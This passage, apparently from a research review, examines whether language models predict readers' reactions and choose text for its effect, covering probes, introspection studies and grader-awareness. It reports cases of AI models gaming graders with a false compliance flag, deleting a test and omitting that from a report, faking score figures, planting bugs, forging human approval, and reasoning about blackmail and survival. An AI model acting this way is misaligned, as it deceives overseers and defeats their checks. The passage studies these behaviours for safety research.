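Studies of persuasion are the obvious place to look for evidence that models represent how a reader will react. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B to detect whether persuasion had succeeded, the target's personality, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, about 100 for each label, and tested them on other synthetic dialogues and on real conversations in which one person tried to get another to donate to charity.

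In the real conversations, which lasted about 20 turns, the probe for success did best on the target's replies at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people usually said whether they would donate. In the synthetic dialogues, the target tended to decide in the last turn or two, and the probe did poorly until then. It also wrongly classified a cheerful goodbye as a sign of success. The probe was evidently detecting a decision the target had already stated. To show that the model was predicting the decision, the probe would have to detect it before the target replied, and preferably before the persuader had finished writing.

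The personality probes don't provide the missing evidence. No method was consistently best at estimating the target's traits. Low agreeableness and high neuroticism scores flagged many failed persuasion attempts early, but in the example that Jaipersaud and colleagues examined closely, the neuroticism score peaked just as the person was refusing to donate.

Another limitation is that Llama only read these conversations, which people and GPT models had written. Its activations could therefore show at best how a third party follows an argument. To find out whether a persuader predicts the effect of its words, researchers would have to examine the persuader's own activations as it writes.

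The closest thing to a direct observation is in a single training transcript of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros, but it used one and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value True. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder described the model as reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output. If the description is right, the model anticipated how something would respond to its text. But the description could be a confabulation, and the grader might well have been a program rather than a person.

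Models can predict reactions when developers train them to. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to write a draft, predict in words how the user would reply, and revise the draft before showing it. The user replies only to the draft that the assistant shows, so a simulated user replies to the discarded ones. Training then makes the assistant assign higher probability to these replies. This produces a predicted reaction to each of several drafts, which is what r(m, y) stands for. But the assistant writes these predictions out as text because it was trained to, which doesn't show that an ordinary model computes anything similar inside a single pass through the network.

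A model's activations can contain information about what it will do later. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained probes on reasoning models' middle-layer activations at the end of each sentence to estimate how likely the model was to behave in a certain way later in its output. The estimates were much better than always guessing the average. Researchers could train the same sort of probe to predict what the reader will do.

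A successful probe of that kind could still be misleading. If managers always halt a migration after a candid report, a probe can predict the halt perfectly from a network that represents only that the report will be candid, and nothing about the manager. The probe could also succeed by detecting only a trait of the manager, such as impatience. A predicted reaction has to depend on both the text and the reader. None of these studies has found an internal state in an ordinary model that depends on both in this way, or shown that changing such a state alters what the model writes.

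## How models represent themselves

A manager would probably react to a candid report in much the same way no matter who wrote it. A network could therefore predict the reaction as it might predict the next scene of a story, without connecting the prediction to its own output. To choose a report for its effect, the network would have to make that connection, which requires some sort of self-model, though perhaps a very simple one.

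### Four kinds of self-model

Researchers apply the idea of a self-model to at least four different things. An agent may represent that it is an AI assistant and not, say, the engineer whose instructions it is following (its *identity*). It may distinguish text it wrote from text that came from elsewhere (*authorship*). It may have information about its own *tendencies*, such as a habit of playing down failures. And it may be able to detect its own *internal states*, for example that its activations currently encode the failed check.

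A learned habit needs none of these, and audience adaptation needs almost none. A network that represents the manager as busy can put the summary first whether it is writing as itself, drafting an email for the engineer or continuing a novel, as long as it keeps track of who is addressing whom. Context-triggered behaviour can depend on identity, because the role a network is playing is part of the context. Given the same log, a network might write one report as "an AI agent" and a different one as "a site engineer".

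To choose an output by its predicted effect, a model must link its own output to later events, but the link can be simple. A chess program compares the positions that would follow from its legal moves. It needs a rule that connects each move to the next position, but it doesn't need a representation of what it is. The migration agent would likewise need some state that links the words it is about to write to the page the manager will read. It would not need to detect its own internal states. Information about its tendencies would help only with longer plans, for instance if it had to predict how it would answer the manager's next question.

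### The Assistant as a character

Current models often can't identify themselves precisely. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which AI model they thought they were. The models named the right family, such as Claude, but not their version or tier, such as Haiku or Opus. In a normal chat interface, the system prompt supplies these facts. The experiments were quick, but they suggest that training gives a model only a general idea of what it is.

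Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this general idea in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They treated the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train chat models to play, as one character among many. For each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, they used five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They kept the replies in which a judge model found that the model had taken on the role, and averaged the activations over all the tokens. They also collected replies in which the model answered as itself. The *Assistant Axis* at a given layer is

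v = a(Assistant) − average of a(role) over all roles,

where a(Assistant) and a(role) are the average activations for the default character and for a role that the model played fully.

Lu and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction among the roles ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant almost at the consultants' end. This direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in each model's middle layer. The characters therefore seem to differ inside the network mainly in how closely they resemble the Assistant, although a different list of roles might have produced a different leading direction.

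To test what the axis does, the researchers told the models to act as a lawyer, a debugger or another professional and asked questions such as "What is your name?" In the debugger's role, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical prose. Without steering, prompts that assigned the models a villainous role produced harmful answers between 65 and 89 per cent of the time. Steering towards the Assistant made all three models less likely to give such answers.

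A gentler intervention, *activation capping*, acts only when the activation has moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto the axis, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds 3v to raise it to 5. If the projection is 7, the activation stays the same. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

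The axis may have little to do with being an AI. Lu and colleagues also added it to base models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. The axis seems to represent helpful, professional people at first and to become associated with AI only in later training. Like the deployment directions discussed above, it mixes several properties, so a low score could mean that the model is playing a human, being unhelpful or writing melodrama.

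Users can move a model along the axis without meaning to. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant's end when the user wanted help with code or writing, and drifted away when the user disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. This complicates any experiment that changes the reader. If a model replies differently to a distressed user than to a calm one, it may have adapted to the user's distress, or the message may have shifted it towards a character who would reply that way to anyone.

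### How the chat template changes self-description

The format of the input also affects how a model describes itself. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight small chat models questions that invite self-description, such as "What does it feel like to be you?" With the chat template, 53 per cent of replies included a disclaimer, such as saying that the writer was only an AI without feelings, and 1 per cent claimed some experience. When the same questions were in plain text, 36 per cent included a disclaimer and 15 per cent claimed some experience. Base versions of the models wrote disclaimers in 12 per cent of replies.

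Maczan then built a difference-of-means direction for disclaimers in three of the models. The table shows the share of replies with a disclaimer before and after adding this direction to runs without the template.

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

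In Llama and Gemma, a random direction of the same length had little effect. In Qwen, the random direction lowered the rate of disclaimers by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 points for subtracting the disclaimer direction from runs with the template. Almost any disturbance may reduce Qwen's disclaimers, so the better evidence for that model is that adding the disclaimer direction increased them.

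The weights and the questions were the same with and without the template, so what these models write about themselves depends partly on how the question is formatted. The template seems to trigger the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the network represents itself as deployed. Without the template, the question resembles part of a document, and the network may be continuing it as a fictional machine's monologue.

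### The Assistant's point of view

Post-training, the stages after next-token prediction, also changes what a network computes while it reads the user's message. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a released model and its base version. In one prompt, a user reported taking Tylenol and added "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the lens's top words for the released model included "safe" when the dose was an ordinary 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000. For the base model, they were "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses.

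The two models wrote similar replies, so the main difference was how early the assessment appeared. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" also tended to appear earlier in the released model when users mentioned a death in passing, though this comparison used only nine prompts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a chat model no longer has to predict the user's next word, so it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare the Assistant's response.

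If so, when researchers look for a reader model in the user's message, a probe trained there to detect that a person is in danger could instead be detecting a warning that the model is about to write. The descriptions that mentioned Russian, discussed above, had the same ambiguity.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the lens at the token that opens the model's turn. The same happened in long conversations where the character had gradually drifted, but not when the model was acting as Claude, and never in the base model. The network apparently retains some trace of the difference between the role and its default character. However, "disclaimer" could also reflect a tendency to add a caveat to the reply.

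### Recognising its own text

Researchers usually test whether a model can recognise its own writing by showing it a text and asking if it is the author, or by asking it to pick its own text from several. Some models pass and others fail, but Pascal (2026) argues in *Do LLMs pass the mirror test?* that neither result is very informative. One problem is that a model may tend to name its own family of models as the author whatever the text, as may have happened in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

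Pascal compares these tests to the mirror test for animals, which dogs fail. The researcher Alexandra Horowitz gave dogs their own scent, both unaltered and mixed with aniseed oil. The dogs paid little attention to the unaltered scent but investigated the mixture longer than anything else in the experiment, which suggests that they expected their own scent to smell a certain way. The equivalent for a language model would be to change something in its earlier messages and see whether it responds.

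In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested Claude models using a *prefill*, which is text that someone else puts into the model's turn in the chat template. The template's markers label this text as the model's own. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled a random word such as "bread" as the answer. When asked in the next message whether it had meant to say that, the model typically replied that the word was an accident.

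The model could have worked out afresh what it would have said, or used activations from before the forced word. To test this, Lindsey repeated the conversation with a vector for "bread" added to those earlier activations. Claude Opus 4.1 then said less often that it hadn't meant to say the word, and sometimes gave a made-up reason for choosing it. Adding the vector after the forced word did not have this effect, so the answer must depend partly on the earlier activations. The model may be checking the word against what it had been going to say. Alternatively, the vector may have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, and the model may have judged only whether the word fitted.

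A network can also detect that a prefill is out of character without correcting it. Gurnee and colleagues first had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then prefilled its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately after the prefill, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more strongly than in the base model. The model still argued for the prefill in 88 per cent of cases, compared with only 3 per cent when the prefill was a factual error or attributed an implausible preference to someone else.

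These experiments all concern text that already exists. To choose words by their predicted effect, a network would have to link words it has not yet written to what happens when somebody reads them. The couplet that ended in "rabbit", described above, shows that a network can represent one of its own words before writing it, but it does not show that the network represents a reader's response to that word.

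### Tendencies and abilities

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way, such as making risky decisions, can describe that behaviour when asked. One explanation is that the network has learned about its own behaviour. Later work by Bozoukov and colleagues, which Maczan cites, suggests a simpler possibility. They used fine-tuning to produce this kind of self-description, then reproduced it with a single steering vector. A vector that makes risky options more probable might also make the word "bold" more probable when the model is asked about itself. The description would then be accurate because it has the same cause as the behaviour, even if the network had no separate representation of its tendency.

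Binder and colleagues found evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. They fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. It may have partly computed the answer it would give and read the property from the result. This ability would help a network that compared possible reports, since it would have to anticipate what it was going to write, but it would still need to predict what the manager would do.

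Models are much worse at estimating their abilities. Variengien asked them to estimate their Epoch Capability Index, a general measure of a model's performance, and found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave similar figures. Letting models search the web and test themselves by writing code barely changed their estimates. Most of that small change came from models that worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must be a later release. Variengien suspects that published descriptions of earlier models shape these self-models more than the models' experience in training.

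A tendency learned in training can show up in a model's activations even when it is irrelevant to the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. At the start of the model's replies, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" alongside words such as "ai", "assistant" and "bot", even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither "reward" nor "bias" appeared in a version trained without the hidden aim.

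The network might be representing the aim as its own, or the topic it was trained on might simply have become active everywhere. Another model, trained to cheat on programming tasks, gives some support to each interpretation. Words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared as soon as the model had been trained on invented documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. But they were strongest when the researchers made the reply begin with "I", which suggests a link to the model's identity.

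### Detecting an injected concept

If a model could reliably report its internal states, an engineer could ask the migration agent whether it had been trying to keep the manager calm. Lindsey's main experiment, *concept injection*, tests for this ability by creating a state whose content the experimenter controls. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that experimenters could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector during this exchange in some trials but not in others.

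A trial counted as a success if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. With the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models reported one, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below 4 per cent.

To test whether adding a vector merely made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. The number of yes answers did not rise. The explanation in the prompt made a large difference, however. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 replies suggested that Opus 4.1 had detected the injection.

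Lindsey's definition of introspection requires an accurate description that depends causally on the state described, without relying on text the model has already written. The network must also represent the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey's experiment tests causal dependence well, and successful answers come too early for the model to have inferred the concept from its own text. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment gives only indirect evidence that the network represents the state as its own.

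### A default answer of "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how detection works in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 and traced the effect:

1. The vector activates many features in the layers just after it. Macar and colleagues call these *evidence carriers*. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active the further the activations move in a particular direction. Some relate to the concept, such as features for geology when the concept is granite.
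2. The evidence carriers suppress *gate* features in layers 45 to 61, which normally promote the answer "no".
3. Once the gates are weak enough, the model can report an injection. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, the model's detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Whether the model reports an injection therefore depends on whether something has switched off its usual denial, and the experimenters could do that without injecting a concept.

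The denial seems to come from preference training. Macar and colleagues tested Olmo models from successive stages of training. The base model and the version trained to imitate example replies reported injections at least as often when there were none as when there were. Olmo detected injections with almost no false alarms only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training on the preferred replies alone did not produce this ability.

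Post-training can also stop a model from reporting injected concepts that it has detected. In Gemma, removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied in its replies that concepts had been injected, although its intermediate layers contained clear signs of them. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI works, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only 0.6 per cent more false alarms. The model's answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up from 0.61, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect identification.

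### Introspection or something simpler

In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models, compared accurate reports with the denials of mental states that models give because they identify as AIs, and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. Shiller describes the results as messy but concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it.

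One such factor is a general push towards "yes", which *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues can explain positive answers to yes-or-no questions about injections. The blog post *Introspection or entropy* tests for the same push on unrelated factual questions and concludes that current open models do not introspect in Lindsey's sense. Macar and colleagues report that Godet found a similar shift in a Mistral model for the question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", although Godet also found above-chance detection on a task that did not require a yes-or-no answer.

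Lindsey's control counted answers, so it could miss a shift in the underlying scores. Suppose the score for "no" exceeds the score for "yes" by 10 on a factual question and by 5 on the question about injections. If these are the only possible answers, the chance of a "yes" to the question about injections is about 0.7 per cent. A push of 5 towards "yes" on both questions raises that chance to 50 per cent, but raises the chance of a "yes" to the factual question only to 0.7 per cent, so the control would show almost no effect. A better test asks the model to choose between alternatives, for example by identifying which of several sentences the experimenter disturbed, because a general push towards "yes" doesn't help it choose.

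A model may also detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is internal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to their input. They also re-examined a task in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers with access only to the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. Macar and colleagues' mechanism is compatible with this criticism, because a network can have an elaborate circuit for detecting disturbances without representing their source.

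Some apparent introspection requires no special access to a model's internal states. In one experiment in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues had models reason about their own temperature setting. A model could infer a high temperature from the erratic text it had just written, but so could anyone else who read it. Song and colleagues therefore propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

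The Jacobian lens provides evidence that does not rely on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82 per cent of trials in the post-trained model, compared with 30 per cent in the base model, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent, compared with 17 per cent. The model may have been representing its own failure to suppress the concept. But the instruction alone might have brought up these words, and there were hardly any successful trials to compare with the failures.

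Shiller's reanalysis does not settle the question for Claude, because outsiders cannot inject vectors into its activations. Shiller argues that researchers who can should now have to show that their models really differ from the open ones. Even by Lindsey's figures, Opus 4.1 failed in about four out of five trials, although the prompt had told it what to look for and Lindsey had chosen the layer and injection strength that worked best. So if the migration agent denied having considered the manager's reaction, that would be very weak evidence that it had not.

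## From representing a reader to choosing text for its effect

A model's own account of its motives is weak evidence, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it chooses text for its effect on readers. They first need to specify what the network would have to compute to make that choice.

### The required computation

If the migration agent chose its report by predicted effect, the network would need five things:

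1. *Candidate texts*: at least two possible reports, or two ways to continue a sentence, such as "a few minor items" and "a failed check".
2. *A predicted reaction* to each candidate, for example that the manager will close the email or phone the engineer.
3. *A predicted outcome* of each reaction, such as the migration continuing or stopping.
4. *A value* for each outcome, meaning an internal state that favours some outcomes over others.
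5. *Selection*, which makes the candidate with the best expected outcome more probable.

For a candidate text y and a reader model m, the first four steps amount to computing

Q(y) = Σ P(reaction | y, m) · P(outcome | reaction) · V(outcome),

where the sum runs over the possible reactions and outcomes. Suppose the manager would stop the migration 70 per cent of the time after a candid report and 10 per cent of the time after a cheerful one. If V is 1 when the migration continues and 0 when it stops, the candid report scores 0.3 and the cheerful one 0.9. If V is the other way round, because the network favours an intact database over a finished job, the candid report wins by 0.7 to 0.1. The same reader model can therefore lead to either report. And if nobody will read the report, both candidates get the same score, so predicted effects give no reason to prefer either.

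A network wouldn't have to compute these quantities explicitly or one at a time, and could spread the work over layers, tokens and written reasoning. Within one pass, each step can use only the results of earlier layers, so a long chain of steps needs many layers. In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-70B used about layers 20 to 56 of its 80 to look up what a character believed, which leaves little room to predict a reaction and compare outcomes. But the network could work out some of this as it processes the instructions, store the results at those tokens and retrieve them later through attention. Written reasoning removes the limit on depth, because every word the model writes goes back in at the first layer, and it also lets a monitor read the comparison.

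### Candidates and selection in a rhyme

The best evidence for the first and last steps comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit. Using attribution graphs, they traced the word "rabbit" back to the line break after the first line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line.

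The planned ending also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a lead-up that suited "habit" instead. They also suppressed both endings and added a "green" feature at one token at a time, which changed the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time.

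Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their tools miss some plans. They also estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples come from that quarter.

In Claude Opus 4.6, editing the plan from a rabbit to a mouse changed the rhyme only about half the time, and replacing the whole activation had no effect. In Haiku 3.5, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder for the layer where the earlier work had located the plan, and replacing the whole activation consistently produced "mouse". The choice of layer may therefore explain the weaker results in Opus 4.6.

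Together, these experiments show that a network can represent two candidates before it writes either, and that its choice between them shapes the words leading up to the one it chooses. It could plan a phrase like "a few minor items" in the same way. But whether two words rhyme depends only on the words, so a network can choose a rhyme without predicting what anybody will think of it. The edited descriptions also contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the steering might simply have made those words more likely.

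### A stated reward

A second experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids that problem and comes closer to the fourth step, a value. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a short formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number, but with it the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to the reward for even numbers and to a suspicion that this was an alignment test. They also suggested that the model was still deciding between an odd and an even answer.

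The researchers then edited the descriptions at the closing bracket of the reward tag, changing "reward" to "penalty", and turned the difference into a steering vector. Adding the vector at that token alone made odd answers much more common. Random vectors had less effect, and the model still answered with a number every time. Neither word is a possible answer here, so the vector can't have worked just by making the inserted word more likely. It seems to have changed a state that the choice of number depended on.

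The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A simpler interpretation is that the model may have treated the formula as a statement that the operator wanted even numbers, since operators normally use the system prompt to give instructions. Changing "reward" to "penalty" would reverse that instruction too.

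The experiment adapts a task by Nitishinskaya and Schoen. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a version where the hint favours odd numbers and warns that such results are tricky to interpret. The results partly measure which reading of the situation a model leans towards, and a model told that some answer will get it shut down might not act as if that were true.

Whichever interpretation is right, the model didn't choose the answer to please the person reading it. Following the formula made the answer worse for its only human reader, who had asked for an odd number and could see at once that 42 is even. The model also didn't have to predict anyone's reaction, because the formula scores the number directly.

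There is also causal evidence that a network's choices can depend on states that represent standards of conduct. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained the model only on its answers to these questions. Its behaviour then improved on tasks where nobody asked the question, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the Jacobian lens during those tasks. Removing the corresponding directions largely reversed the improvement. A state like this could make the migration agent's report candid, but it would promote candour regardless of what the manager did next.

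### Graders

A *grader* is a person, a program or another model that scores a model's output in training or in a test. Like a reader, it receives the text and responds to it, and in training its scores change the model's weights. Graders are therefore the closest thing to a reader that researchers have studied in such detail.

Some models reason openly about graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The version on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that such reasoning increased in o3 and newer models during some of their reinforcement learning for capabilities. It increased in games and tests of ability as well as in alignment tests. This evidence comes from written reasoning, so it doesn't cover cases where a model takes a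 grader into account without writing about it.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the new model, describes two possible cases of that kind, both from training. One is the false flag mentioned above, the line No_macro_used=True at the top of a script that did use macros. At those tokens, the verbalizer described a "compliance marker" meant for "potential checkers" and a trick to get past "code-checking heuristics". Another description included speculation about what the grader would check in the file format.

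If these descriptions are accurate, they cover more of the five steps than any other case, since they include a piece of text, a predicted reaction to it and a reason to want that reaction. However, the predicted reaction is a program's. A person who read the script would find the macros just below the flag, so the flag makes sense mainly as a message to software that searches for keywords. The model could also have developed a habit of adding such labels because training had rewarded it. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected the output.

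In the other case, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a test that had been passing. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It later reported that all five tests passed, but didn't mention the deletion. Just after the deletion, the verbalizer's descriptions included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". They referred to a grader at about 10 per cent of tokens. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for graders. Anthropic trusts the descriptions because there were so many, and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader feature.

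This case resembles the status report more closely, because the final message omitted something its recipient would have wanted to know. But according to the system prompt, most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass. A verbalizer that recognised this kind of task could guess that a grader was relevant and repeat the guess at many tokens. The descriptions Anthropic quotes also come from the deletion and the deliberation before it, so they don't explain why the final message omitted this information.

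Anthropic ran a causal test on a related state, using an early version of the same model. The company built one direction from prompts that differed in whether anyone was monitoring or reviewing the output, and two others for recognising tests and for behaving differently when observed. Suppressing these directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception of users rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Directions built from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no significant effect. A state that encodes review thus seems to restrain the model somewhat, but the experiment does not distinguish a human reviewer from an automated one, and it provides little evidence about the wording of reports.

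A later system card from Anthropic covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding environments where models were likely to exploit the grader showed hidden awareness of grading, and in 6 per cent the model was actively exploiting the grader. The awareness changed how the models presented their work, but not the code. The models hedged more, used phrases like "as you asked" and made a show of being transparent. Human readers would also respond to this style, so a model that learned it for graders could affect people without representing them.

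The same summary suggests that a model can have this awareness and still report fairly honestly. When asked to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so dishonestly 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for Fable 5 and 6.0 per cent for Mythos 5.

### A model trained to please reward models

The model that researchers understand in most detail has a reward model as its audience. It is the altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 mentioned above, which Marks and colleagues built in 2025. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, then trained it to act on 47 of them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have released an open version of the model, and report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) that four teams of people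 investigated the original in an auditing game.

The biases that the model was never trained to exhibit are the most informative. One was reward models' supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model began adding such verses, so it must have learned something more general than 47 separate habits. Lindsey and colleagues found several features related to reward-model biases that helped to produce these verses. Suppressing the features cut the probability of adding a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. In another example, the model answered a question about law schools and then told the user to call the emergency services if they ever saw a crime, or to remember to vote. It did one or the other in 98 per cent of samples, and in 6 per cent after the researchers suppressed the features.

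The mechanism was different for chocolate, which had been part of the training. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", and the bias features contributed only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, promoted the word directly, although they had nothing to do with chocolate. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a similar result in a game, where a program rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level learned to run to the right. The soup answer still depended partly on the bias features, since steering against them changed it to "vegetables". One network can apparently reach the same word both through a learned habit and through a representation of what its audience prefers.

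The chat format also matters. The clearest bias feature was active in all 100 short chat prompts the researchers tried, but in only one after they removed the chat formatting. The format seems to activate the model's representation of its audience, and the topic then determines which of the audience's supposed preferences the model acts on.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited this model using an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent succeeded if it established that the model represented its odd behaviour as exploiting known flaws in reward models. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then ran the autoencoder over the reply and got descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs gave the agent features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for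 the idea that connects them. The autoencoder did not help the agent find significantly more of the biases.

Neither tool's training data included the invented documents. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study, and some of its descriptions named the study. It might have recognised chocolate in an activation and supplied the explanation from memory. Such a description would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence that the activation contained the explanation. The experiments that suppressed features don't depend on the verbalizer, so they are better evidence that the model uses what it represents about reward models.

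This comes close to choosing text for an audience, but the audience is imaginary and isn't the person who receives the text. Somebody who asked about law schools did not need advice about crime. The invented study also included which texts score well, so the model could match a topic to a rule without having to predict how a particular reader would react to a particular sentence.

### "Leverage" and "manipulation"

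In some alignment tests, the intended reader is a person, at least within the story. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read the blackmail scenario described above. The top words included "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal" at the emails about the executive's affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" at the announcement of the shutdown. At the last position before the model's turn, they included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

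Blackmail depends on how the victim reacts to a message, so a plan to use it would include a prediction about a human reader. But words such as "leverage" could also appear in the lens readout because the model understood the plot. For a given prompt, the activations before the reply are the same whether the model goes on to threaten the executive or to refuse. It refused in all 180 unaltered runs, so "leverage" in the readout can't mean that it had chosen blackmail and shows at most that the network represented the option.

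The readouts from Opus 4.6 were taken while the model was doing something wrong. In one test, it had to improve a system's performance score and edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. In another test, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to plant one and claim to have found it. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed its plan, and "fake" at the word "add". In a third, the model had a subagent approve its action, then passed the approval off as a human's. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message.

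"Manipulation" could refer to the data the model was changing or to something done to a reader. "Fake" and "fraud" describe the act, not what the network predicted about the person it might deceive. "Realistic" is more suggestive of a reader, because figures need to look realistic only if somebody will look at them. Gurnee and colleagues think the word probably reflects an intention to make the figures plausible. But a single word can't show whether the network represented a person, a checking program or just what such figures usually look like.

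### A tool result the user could not see

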